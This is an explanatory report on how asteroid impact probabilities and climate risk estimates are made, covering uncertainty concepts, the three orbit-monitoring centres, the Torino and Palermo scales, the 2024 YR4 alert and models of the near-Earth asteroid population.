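# How expert risk estimates for asteroid impact and climate change are made and compared

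## What the two hazards are and what experts are asked to judge

Most people can judge the risks of asteroid impact and climate change only by relying on experts. An asteroid impact is a collision between Earth and a body of rock or metal that orbits the Sun. Climate change here means the warming of the planet by greenhouse gases that humans release, together with its consequences. Scientists estimate how large each danger is, and governments plan around their estimates. Experts in both fields have a reputation for agreeing, but their agreement is always about particular claims, and an expert can accept one claim about a hazard while doubting another.

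### The physics of the two hazards

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth-Sun distance of the Sun. About 99% are asteroids, according to the glossary entry *NEO (Near-Earth Object)* from NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS). The label does not predict an impact, and most of these objects are far from Earth at any given time. Astronomers knew of about 42,000 of them in July 2026, according to the Catalina Sky Survey's *What are NEOs?*.

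An asteroid's size matters more than the number of asteroids, because impact energy grows with the cube of diameter. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, and a sphere's mass is its density times its volume, so an asteroid of diameter D, density ρ and speed v has energy E = (π/12) ρ v² D³. The physicist Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, applies this to the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which was about 10 km wide and released roughly 100 million megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). An asteroid half as wide, with the same density and speed, would release about an eighth of that energy.

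The cube law also turns uncertainty about an asteroid's size into much greater uncertainty about its impact energy. Observers usually infer a new asteroid's size from its brightness, which is unreliable because a small reflective object can look as bright as a large dark one. NASA's *2023 PDC Impact Risk* (2023), a briefing for a planetary-defense exercise, gave its hypothetical asteroid a diameter of 150 to 2,000 metres, with corresponding energies of 54 to 160,000 megatons. The diameters vary by a factor of about 13 and the energies by a factor of about 3,000, mostly because of the cube law.

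The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) groups near-Earth objects by size. Up to 1,000 are wider than 1 km and could have global effects. Astronomers had found about 95% of these, and none was on course to hit Earth. As many as 25,000 are wider than 140 metres and could devastate a region, and astronomers had found about 42% of them. More than 230,000 are wider than 50 metres, enough to destroy the core of a city, and astronomers had found fewer than 8%. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, injuring about 1,600 people, was the size of a house, and nobody had detected it beforehand.

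Climate change happens more slowly. Sunlight heats the land and sea, which give off that heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the infrared and sends some of it back down. As people burn coal, oil and gas, carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, less heat leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface warms until the two balance again.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists have to estimate it. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the warming from carbon dioxide alone is approximately S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity, C the present concentration and C₀ the starting one. If the concentration is 50% above its starting level, a sensitivity of 2°C implies about 1.2°C of eventual warming, and a sensitivity of 4°C implies about 2.3°C. Future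 warming also depends on how much gas people will emit. Climate scientists usually handle this with conditional estimates, which are probabilities that hold only if a stated assumption, such as an emissions path, comes true.

An asteroid impact either happens or does not, so experts estimate its probability. Warming is already under way, and the main question is how strong it will be.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

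Boslough defines risk as probability times consequences. An impact that happens on average once in a million years and kills 100 million people contributes 100 expected deaths per year, although in nearly every year it kills nobody. This definition lets analysts compare rare disasters with common ones, but it fails if the loss of humanity counts as infinitely bad. Any probability of extinction above zero then gives an infinite risk, so the calculation can't rank extinction risks against each other.

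Analysts therefore also sort hazards by how bad the worst outcome would be, but their definitions differ. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, compares these definitions with others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive but that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A paper submitted to the UN's disaster-risk office defines a global catastrophe as one that causes more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about 10 million people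 every year, so the paper's definition presumably covers only new and sudden events. On that reading, it is unclear whether slow harms such as climate change would count.

The definition used affects how readers interpret an expert's statement. Boslough calls near-Earth objects "a major existential threat". He also argues that a 5-km asteroid would kill billions but probably not end the species, and that astronomers would already have found any 10-km asteroid on a collision course. Comets arriving from the outer solar system are a rarer exception. Under the American statute, most of what he describes is global catastrophic risk. Under Bostrom's definition, whether it counted as existential risk would depend on whether civilization recovered.

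### Four claims that experts can agree on

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* lists the questions risk analysts usually ask: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences are and how certain anyone is about the answers. For asteroid impact and climate change, it helps to split the consequences into physical effects and human harm, because different evidence bears on each. Experts can then make four kinds of claim, about what can go wrong, how likely it is, its physical effects and the harm to people, and the question of certainty applies to all four.

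| Claim | Asteroid impact | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists | Objects cross Earth's path, and some will hit | Human greenhouse gases are warming the planet |
| How probable or strong it is | The chance of a hit by a given object, or by any object of a given size, in a stated period | The amount and speed of warming |
| What it does physically | Blast, heat, tsunami, dust in the upper air | Higher seas, drought, extreme weather, lost habitat |
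| How many people it harms | Deaths, given where it lands and who has left | Deaths and losses, given how societies respond |

Boslough writes that scientists no longer dispute that greenhouse gases from human activity are the main cause of warming, or that near-Earth objects are a danger. He also describes substantial uncertainty about how fast and how far temperatures will rise, and says that uncertainty dominates planetary defense too. He is one specialist describing two fields, and he asserts the agreement without measuring it. For climate, other researchers have counted how many papers and scientists agree.

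Specialists agree that asteroids 190 metres wide exist and sometimes hit Earth, but that doesn't settle how much harm one would do. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, draw on simulations of millions of impacts to describe the possible effects. An impact over open ocean could kill nobody, while an object of 180 to 200 metres hitting a densely populated region has a small chance of affecting a million people. The harm depends on the asteroid's speed, angle and composition, and on whether people evacuate the target area in time. Two astronomers who agree completely about the orbit could therefore estimate very different death tolls.

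To estimate how many people will starve because of climate change, an expert must estimate the warming, then the change in rainfall over particular farmland, then the loss of crops, and finally how traders, governments and migrants will respond. Boslough ranks projections of drought and famine as more uncertain than projections of temperature. He also considers the losses that spread from any large disaster through disease, migration and war impossible to quantify, even though they may make up most of the total. Experts who agree that human greenhouse gas emissions are warming the planet can therefore still disagree widely about how many people will die as a result.

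Estimates described as "conservative" may also err in opposite directions in the two fields. Boslough points out that climate scientists tend to write about the most probable future, and that for them a conservative estimate stays close to what colleagues already expect. This tends to understate the danger. In planetary defense, the word comes from safety engineering, where a conservative assumption leaves a margin for rare and severe events.

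### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. For example, the next roll of a fair die is unpredictable no matter how long anyone studies the die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is fair, and more evidence can reduce it. Boslough uses the terms this way, as does *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review of the field. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has described a general consensus on this usage in probabilistic risk assessment.

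The RAND study reverses the usual meanings of "aleatory" and "epistemic". Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" for uncertainty about things that are known or knowable in principle, such as the chance of a large impact, which observation and orbital modelling can provide. They use "epistemic" for factors "both unknown and not knowable", such as the true probability of nuclear war. They say research can turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, whereas in ordinary usage research reduces epistemic uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, quotes a definition that uses "the unknowables" for aleatory uncertainty, the opposite of the RAND usage.

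RAND draws a real distinction between quantities that evidence can determine and quantities that it cannot, but other writers have separate terms for the second group. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses "deep uncertainty" for epistemic uncertainty that experts are unlikely to agree on how to quantify, and Kutej and Rass use "ignorance" for cases where nobody can list the possible outcomes. These terms make it unnecessary to reverse the older meanings of "aleatory" and "epistemic". From here on, this report uses "aleatory" to mean chance and "epistemic" to mean lack of knowledge, including when describing RAND's findings.

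Even in the usual sense, the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends partly on the analyst. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. Boslough treats undiscovered asteroids as if their paths were random. Once observers find one and compute a harmless orbit, they remove it from the random population, and the assessed risk falls although nothing in space has changed. A known asteroid either will or will not hit on a given date, so its impact probability mostly reflects what astronomers have yet to learn. That probability is the share of its possible orbits that hit, weighted by how well they fit the observations. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity is also epistemic, whereas year-to-year variation in the weather is largely aleatory.

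A single probability can hide much epistemic uncertainty. In 2013 Davide Farnocchia and others studied Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres wide that will pass close to Earth in 2029. If it went through one of several narrow "keyholes" on that pass, it would return and hit Earth in a later year. The outcome depended on the Yarkovsky effect, a tiny push that an asteroid gets as it gives off heat, and therefore on properties such as size, density and spin, which nobody had measured well. The team assumed one probability distribution for each property and calculated the chance of impact as seven in a billion for 2036 and three in a million for 2068.

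*Impact Probability Under Aleatory And Epistemic Uncertainties* (Tardioli, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2020) revisited the 2013 problem, varying the distributions themselves to find the combination that gave the highest impact probability. The upper bound for 2036 was 5 in 100,000, about seven thousand times the earlier figure of seven in a billion. For 2068 it was 1.6 in 100,000, only about five times the earlier figure. The 2036 keyhole lay in the thin tail of the original distribution, where a change of assumptions matters most. The team chose deliberately wide ranges, and later measurements superseded both sets of numbers. But two groups that shared the 2013 assumptions would have agreed on seven in a billion for 2036, and their agreement would not have been evidence that the assumptions were right.

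### Agreement and certainty

Experts can agree on a risk estimate and still be uncertain about the outcome. If every centre that computes orbits gives an asteroid a 3% chance of hitting, they all agree that it will probably miss. Something similar happened with the asteroid Apophis in December 2004. Tardioli and colleagues recount that two monitoring systems, Sentry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and NEODyS in Italy, both reported a chance of a few percent that it would hit in April 2029. Further observations ruled that impact out, but the earlier estimates were not mistakes, because they fairly summarised the observations available at the time. The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025 followed a similar course.

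Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* divides an analyst's confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the degree to which new information could change the judgement. Agreement among experts shows only that the range of opinion is narrow. That range was narrow for Apophis, but the estimate was still open to change, and further measurements of the asteroid's position overturned it. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate means only that the estimate could easily change, not that the event is improbable.

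Experts can also agree that nobody knows a quantity well. Nugent and colleagues report that in all studies of high-energy impacts, researchers stress the uncertainty of their results, because they have to work from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. One example is the global catastrophe threshold, the size above which an impact is assumed to do worldwide harm. Boslough calls it fuzzy as well as uncertain. Even perfect knowledge might not produce a single number, because the same asteroid might set off soot-producing firestorms and an impact winter if it struck one place, but do little worldwide damage if it fell into a deep ocean basin.

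## How independent centres agree on the chance that a known asteroid will hit

Three systems routinely calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit Earth on a particular date. NASA runs Sentry at CNEOS in California, the European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis near Rome, and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa, runs Clomon-2. The centres work from largely the same observations and talk to each other before publishing their most serious results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. How much weaker depends on which steps each centre carries out alone.

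### From observations to a probability

An observation is a measured position on the sky at a recorded time. Observatories send theirs to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which passes them on to everyone who computes orbits. Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues (2024), in *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System*, describe what ESA's program does next. It starts from a trial orbit and calculates where the asteroid should have appeared at each observation time, given the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon and the largest asteroids. The gap between an observed and a calculated position is a residual. The program then adjusts the orbit until it finds the smallest value of

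Q = (1/m) × Σ wᵢ ξᵢ²

where m is the number of measurements, ξᵢ is a residual and wᵢ is the weight of that measurement. The weight is one divided by the square of the expected error, so a measurement with half the error counts four times as much.

Choosing the weights takes judgement. Aegis assumes a default error for measurements from each observatory. If one telescope supplies more than four measurements within eight hours, the program increases the error it assumes for them, because a telescope's errors on a single night tend to be in the same direction. It also rejects outliers automatically, and the operators can set weights by hand for an asteroid that might hit. Two centres with identical observations can therefore calculate slightly different orbits.

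Many other orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. These orbits form an uncertainty region, which is usually long and thin because the observations determine some features of the orbit much more precisely than others. Aegis picks a series of orbits along the region's longest direction, runs each one forward for 100 years and looks for paths that meet Earth. Sentry uses a different method. A third method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws orbits at random from the region and counts the hits. It makes fewer assumptions, but a sample of a million orbits can't reliably find an impact with a chance much below one in a million, so ESA keeps it for special cases.

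To turn this into a probability, analysts picture a flat target facing the incoming asteroid, with Earth at its centre. The uncertainty region crosses the target as a streak, and the impact probability is the share of the streak that lies on Earth, with orbits that fit the observations better counting for more. Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss, so analysts multiply Earth's radius on the target by √(1 + vₑ²/v²), where vₑ is Earth's escape speed of 11.2 km/s and v is the asteroid's speed as it approaches from far away. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, which would have approached at 13 km/s, the factor is 1.32 and the radius grows from about 6,400 km to 8,400 km.

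### Why the probability often rises before it falls

Suppose the best estimate is that an asteroid will miss Earth's centre by 100,000 km, and that the streak runs straight through Earth. Earth then covers 16,800 km of it. If errors along the streak follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and d is the estimated miss distance, the impact probability is roughly

P ≈ 16,800 / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

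with distances in kilometres. Here is what happens as new observations shrink σ while the best estimate stays where it is:

| Standard deviation σ | Impact probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.7% |
| 300,000 km | 2.1% |
| 100,000 km | 4.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.8% |
| 25,000 km | 0.01% |

The asteroid's estimated impact probability rose sixfold before falling sharply, even though the asteroid was always going to miss. At first, the streak of possible positions is so long that Earth covers very little of it. New observations rule out the distant ends, so Earth covers a larger share of what remains. The probability peaks when σ, the standard deviation of the position along the streak, equals the miss distance. As σ shrinks further, Earth lies in the tail of the distribution, and the probability soon becomes negligible.

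If an asteroid was going to hit, its estimated probability would rise in the same way at first, but it would keep rising to 100%. A rise is therefore no reason to think an impact more or less likely than the current estimate. Neither is the fact that most rises end in a fall, because the estimate already allows for that. Out of 100 asteroids that each have a 1% chance of hitting, the probability will fall to zero for about 99.

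### The Torino and Palermo Scales

Astronomers use two scales to convey how serious a possible impact is. The Torino Scale, meant for the public, combines probability and energy in a whole number from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (a certain global catastrophe). Astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created it in 1999, and it was modified in 2005 after several years of controversial warnings (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). Two or three times a year, an asteroid reaches level 1, and further observations usually return it to 0 within days. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction.

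The level also depends on size, so a large asteroid reaches level 1 at a lower probability of impact than a small one. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search of old telescope images, cites 2025 FA22, an asteroid on the order of 100 metres wide that reached level 1 with only a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact. Further observations ruled out that impact.

Specialists use the Palermo Scale, which Steven Chesley proposed in 2002 with co-authors including Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans. It compares one possible impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object at least as energetic will hit first. The formula is

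PS = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

where P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, f is the background frequency per year and E is the energy in megatons. A value of 0 means that the possible impact is exactly as likely as the background. A value of −2 means that it is a hundredth as likely, and +1 means ten times as likely.

For 2024 YR4, *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) gives an energy of about 6.5 megatons for a collision with the Moon at 14.1 km/s. The asteroid would have struck Earth at about 17 km/s, and energy grows with the square of speed, so the figure for Earth is about 9.4 megatons. The background frequency is then 0.03 × 9.4^(−0.8), or about 0.005 impacts per year, which is one every 200 years. The centres' first computed probability was about 0.05%, eight years before the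 possible impact, which gives PS = log₁₀ [0.0005 / (0.005 × 8)], or about −1.9. This is consistent with *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), which puts the first value above −2. At the later peak probability of 3.1%, the same calculation gives about −0.1, so an impact by this asteroid was nearly as likely as a background impact of at least the same energy over those eight years.

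The Palermo value also depends on the asteroid's size and on the background frequency of impacts, both of which are less certain than the probability. Until the James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid in March 2025, astronomers knew only that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, and the Palermo value differs by 0.85 between the two ends of that range. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides by a CNEOS orbit specialist, puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years, rather than the 200 years that the formula assumes. With the longer interval, the peak value would have been about +1.3, or 20 times the background risk. The true frequency depends mostly on asteroids that nobody has found. All three centres use the same Palermo formula, so they would agree on a value of −0.1 even if the formula overstated the background frequency by a factor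 of 25.

### Why there are three systems

In 1998 Brian Marsden, the director of the Minor Planet Center, predicted that 1997 XF11, a newly discovered asteroid about a kilometre wide, would pass very close to Earth in 2028. Scientists argued over the danger while the press reported it, and eventually ruled out an impact. Fenucci and colleagues trace today's systems to that episode, which convinced astronomers that they needed a systematic way to monitor possible impacts. The Pisa group opened NEODyS in 1999, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Sentry soon afterwards. The two teams agreed to check each other's results whenever a possible impact scored above −2 on the Palermo Scale.

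That rule still holds, and ESA now follows it too. The three centres compare results every day through a private mailing list. If any of them gets a value above −2, all three verify it, investigate any significant difference and coordinate what they publish online.

The Apophis alert of December 2004 peaked at an impact probability of 2.7%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and that the longer record of positions ruled out the impact. Comparing results from Sentry and NEODyS could not have ruled it out.

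Having several centres also means that work can continue if one of them fails. In January 2025, during the alert over 2024 YR4, wildfires near Los Angeles forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to shut down its servers for the first time in decades. One analyst continued CNEOS's work on the asteroid from a home in Idaho, and the two European centres carried on as usual.

Aegis is derived from the software behind NEODyS, and SpaceDyS, the company that develops it, grew out of the Pisa research group. ESA nevertheless calls the results from Aegis completely independent of those from NEODyS and Sentry. ESA began to rely on Aegis only after operators and developers had spent about two years comparing its output with that of the older NEODyS software and found that the two agreed well enough. Agreement between Aegis and NEODyS is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and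 Sentry, which uses a different search method.

### How often Aegis and Sentry agree

Fenucci and colleagues first compared ESA's orbits with those from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For each element of an orbit, such as its size or tilt, they divided the difference between the two values by their combined uncertainty. For about 66% of the 2,857 asteroids with well-established orbits, no element differed by more than the combined uncertainty. For about 10%, at least one element differed by more than twice the combined uncertainty. Among the 21,285 asteroids with less certain orbits, the shares were 88% and 4%.

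This test is lenient because it treats the two orbits as if they came from separate sets of measurements, when the centres mostly fit the same ones. Random errors in separate sets would often put the orbits one unit apart, but orbits fitted to mostly the same measurements should be much closer. A gap of more than two units between an asteroid's two orbits points to real differences in how the centres weight observations, which ones they reject or which physical models they use.

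The comparison of impact probabilities drew on ESA's risk list, which had about 1,500 asteroids, and on its Sentry counterpart. For each asteroid, the team took the most probable impact according to one system and looked for the most probable impact that the other system gave within 20 days of the same date. They then calculated

r = log₁₀ (Aegis probability / Sentry probability)

A value of 0 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means Aegis's figure is about three times Sentry's, and −1 means it is a tenth of Sentry's. The comparison was made once starting from Aegis's impacts and once from Sentry's, and was repeated with different minimum probabilities.

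| Minimum probability | Within a factor of about 3 (from Aegis / from Sentry) | Within a factor of 10 (from Aegis / from Sentry) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 78% / 70% | 91% / 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 75% / 70% | 89% / 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% / 66% | 86% / 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% / 61% | 83% / 83% |

The paper calls this good agreement for the vast majority of cases. That description is fair for a screening system, whose main job is to decide which asteroids need more observation. But the precision is modest, since between a fifth and almost half of the pairs differ by more than a factor of three. When the systems differ a lot, Sentry's probability tends to be higher, which suggests a systematic cause and not just noise.

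The centres' estimates agree within a factor of three least often for the most probable impacts, where agreement would seem to matter most. But very few asteroids reach a 1 in 1,000 chance of impact, so a few difficult cases can change the percentages a lot. One is 2023 VD3, which astronomers observed for only two days as it sped past Earth. Aegis gave it a 0.26% chance of impact and Sentry 0.014%, possibly because Aegis did not allow for errors in the recorded times. For another asteroid, 2016 WN55, Sentry found a possible impact in 2030 and Aegis found none. All the observations came from a single space telescope over four days, and the ESA team could not tell which result was better. Some objects move under forces other than gravity that Aegis could not fully model, and one had probably been launched from Earth. All the asteroids with these largest discrepancies were less than about 20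 metres wide.

The asteroid 2023 DZ2, which was large enough to matter, shows how such gaps usually close. On 16 March 2023, using 31 observations, Aegis gave it 7 chances in a million of hitting in 2027, NEODyS gave it 16 in a million and Sentry gave it 130 in a million. The Palermo values were −3.49 for Aegis, −3.00 for NEODyS and −2.07 for Sentry. Only Sentry's was close to −2, the level that requires a joint check, and none reached it, so the centres published their results as they were. ESA then drew 300,000 random orbits and got about 50 in a million, between the extremes. The next day, 25 more observations shrank the uncertainties in the orbit more than a hundredfold, and all three systems gave about 1 in 1,000. The estimates converged because the tighter orbit left less room for the different methods to produce different results, not because the centres had reconciled them. By 21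 March all three had removed the asteroid from their lists.

### The alert over 2024 YR4

The NASA-funded ATLAS survey discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. All three systems soon calculated a probability of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The Palermo value was above −2, so the teams checked each other's work before publishing.

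According to Borzych, who reviewed the episode for NASA, these first estimates were within 20% of each other. But Aegis and NEODyS rated the asteroid Torino level 1 and CNEOS rated it level 0, because the probability was so close to the boundary between the levels that a trivial difference put the centres on opposite sides. Someone who saw only the Torino levels would have thought the centres disagreed about whether the asteroid deserved attention. New observations raised the CNEOS estimate above the boundary on 29 December.

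The probability kept rising through January, and the gap between the centres widened. Around 21 January, CNEOS had 0.5%, ESA had 0.99% and NEODyS had 0.89%. A factor of two is a small difference by the standard of the Aegis comparison, where it corresponds to an r of only 0.3. It mattered here because the higher estimates were close to 1%, the level at which the asteroid would move from Torino level 1 to level 3. At 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observers and modellers, also warns governments about any object more than about 10 metres wide. A companion group of space agencies considers planning a space mission if the object is also wider than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years.

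Specialists from the three centres met on 22 and 23 January. According to Farnocchia, they reviewed how each centre weighted the observations, which ones it had rejected, how it treated timing errors and how stable its calculated orbit was. The centres gave less weight to data from observatories that had not stated their errors, and left out data from those that had measured positions against outdated star catalogues. Micheli and colleagues explain that by late January the recent positions were so good that the few from around the time of discovery limited the accuracy of the prediction. They remeasured some of these early positions with software made for trailed images, and the ATLAS team found a faint streak from 25 December, two days before the discovery.

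The centres agreed to check each other's data but keep their own methods for computing orbits. They would accept minor differences between their estimates of the chance of impact, but all three estimates should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. Two days later, IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise, and the UN passed it to member states.

In early February, Farnocchia simulated how the impact probability might change as observers kept measuring the asteroid until it faded from view in April. The probability would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst simulated case it rose above 20%. The space agencies decided to postpone mission planning until the asteroid had faded from view. A bright Moon interrupted observations for about a week, and the asteroid became so faint that only large telescopes could follow it.

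On 18 February CNEOS put the probability at 3.1%, the highest figure of the alert, while ESA had 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. The probability then fell to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% the day after, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) reported that all three centres had calculated a chance of 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. On 8 March the centres formally excluded an impact in 2032, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by their staff.

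In a later paper, Farnocchia and co-authors explain the rise and fall in the same way as the numerical example above. The probability rose while the uncertainty region shrank with Earth still near its middle, then fell as Earth moved into the region's tail and finally outside it.

### What unanimity among the centres can detect

The centres agreed on some claims about asteroid 2024 YR4 but not others. From 27 January, they all put the chance of impact above 1%. They never agreed on 3.1%, the figure most people remember. That was CNEOS's estimate, and it was a third higher than NEODyS's on the same day. Official notices gave 3.1% as the peak without the two lower estimates from other centres, which made the agreement look closer than it was.

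The shared crossing of 1% is also weak evidence that the figure was right, because the centres had arranged to cross together. Coordinating was sensible, because if one centre had announced Torino level 3 while another stayed at level 1, governments would have received contradictory advice over a physically meaningless difference. Comparing data probably improved each estimate too. But agreement between three estimates is the strongest confirmation when nobody has adjusted them in light of the others, and Faggioli and colleagues write that the centres worked on outliers and biased data to ensure "convergence among independent analyses". The same problem arises when human experts discuss a question before giving their probabilities.

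Comparing results is a good way to catch errors that only one centre makes, such as a programming mistake, a search method that fails for an unusual orbit, or a badly chosen weight. Sentry and the European systems differ in their methods and much of their code, so the same error is unlikely to occur in both. Other groups have also run their own checks. For example, Japan's space agency analysed 2024 YR4 with software that it also uses to track deep-space probes, and its results were similar throughout, though slightly lower.

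Comparing results is much less likely to catch errors in what the centres share. ESA and CNEOS use basically the same statistical model of measurement errors. Aegis takes the positions of the planets from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and corrects star catalogues with a scheme that Farnocchia helped to develop. Most importantly, the centres use the same observations. During the alert, someone suggested that an image from 2018 showed 2024 YR4, but astronomers rejected the suggestion because the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope. If they had accepted it, the false position could have shifted all three calculations in the same direction, and the centres might have agreed closely on a wrong orbit.

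Observers guard against that kind of error. During the alert, they tried to have two or three telescopes measuring the asteroid in each period, so that comparing the measurements would reveal a fault at any one of them. Radar would have been a stronger check because it measures distance directly, while an ordinary image gives only a direction. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid until about 29 December, but its staff did not yet know that the asteroid mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. Borzych's review concludes that Arecibo could have reached within a week the precision that took optical telescopes months.

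New observations can also test an accepted orbit, as they did for 2024 YR4. When the asteroid faded from view in 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on 22 December 2032. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn more, but de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues photographed it with the Webb telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026 (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). It was the faintest near-Earth object ever detected. Three groups measured the images separately and got consistent positions, half a standard deviation from the position calculated from the 2025 orbit. This is better evidence for the orbit than any agreement between centres, because the centres share data and the new images could have revealed a serious error in it.

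The new orbit also shows how far the centres' estimates were from the true path at the height of the alert. On the flat target described earlier, the asteroid will pass about 280,000 km from Earth's centre. Under the probability formula, a best estimate that far out gives at most about 1.5%, whatever the uncertainty. All three centres gave 2.3% or more, so their best estimates must have been within roughly 180,000 km of Earth. They were all wrong in the same direction by 100,000 km or more because they used the same observations, so comparing their results could not have revealed the error. None of them had made a mistake, since their stated uncertainties were wide enough to include the true path.

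Readers can check the lunar calculation by hand. The 2025 orbit put the asteroid's position along the target at −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal distribution gives about a 4.2% chance of a value in that range, close to the published 4.3%. The Webb images moved the position to −280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km. The nearest edge of the range was then 28 standard deviations away, so the chance of a lunar impact fell to zero.

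## How the risk from undiscovered asteroids is estimated

Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact only for asteroids they have found. For the rest, they estimate an average risk across the whole population. They need to know how many undiscovered objects of each size exist, how often such objects hit Earth and how many people each impact would kill. They then divide the objects into size ranges and add up

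expected deaths per year = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × dᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of undiscovered objects in a size range, pᵢ is the yearly chance that any one of them hits Earth, and dᵢ is the average number of deaths per impact. For large asteroids, specialists know the numbers and the impact rates fairly well. The death tolls are much less certain, and they depend on a threshold that experts chose rather than measured.

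### How many asteroids there are

Catalogues of known asteroids are biased because telescopes detect large, bright and nearby objects more easily than small, dark and distant ones. David Nesvorný and others have corrected for this in a series of population models that began with *NEOMOD* (2023). They estimated which orbits near-Earth objects should follow by simulating asteroids drifting out of eleven parts of the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and adding comets as a twelfth source. They then calculated the chance that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona would have detected an object on each kind of orbit at each level of brightness. If the survey had a 10% chance of detecting a certain kind of object and detected 50, about 500 probably exist.

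The Catalina data give an object's brightness but not its size. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, therefore added measurements from WISE, a space telescope that detected asteroids by their heat. Dark asteroids absorb more sunlight and give off more heat, so WISE was much less likely to miss them than a visible-light telescope. Catalina had detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects and WISE only 428, so the team took the counts from Catalina and the mix of dark and bright surfaces from WISE. They estimate that 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 are wider than 140 metres.

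*NEOMOD 2* (2023) compares its counts with those of Alan Harris and Paul Chodas, who based theirs on how often surveys detect asteroids that are already in the catalogue. If half the asteroids of a certain brightness that a survey detects are already known, the catalogue contains roughly half of all asteroids of that brightness, after a correction for those that are unusually easy to see. The two sets of counts are similar down to a diameter of about 35 metres. Chodas is also an author of *NEOMOD 3*, but the agreement is good evidence because the two methods rely on different assumptions.

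The stated errors may be too small. In 2011 a team led by Amy Mainzer estimated that 981 ± 19 objects were wider than 1 km. The newer estimate, by Nesvorný and colleagues, is lower by 151, about eight times the error Mainzer's team gave. Nesvorný and colleagues think the earlier team used too rough a method to convert brightness into size. Their own error of ±60 doesn't account for the Minor Planet Center's continuing revisions to the brightness of known asteroids. Between October 2022 and March 2023, the number of known objects brighter than the level usually taken to indicate a width of 1 km fell by 49. If that trend continues, Nesvorný's team expects to revise its estimate substantially.

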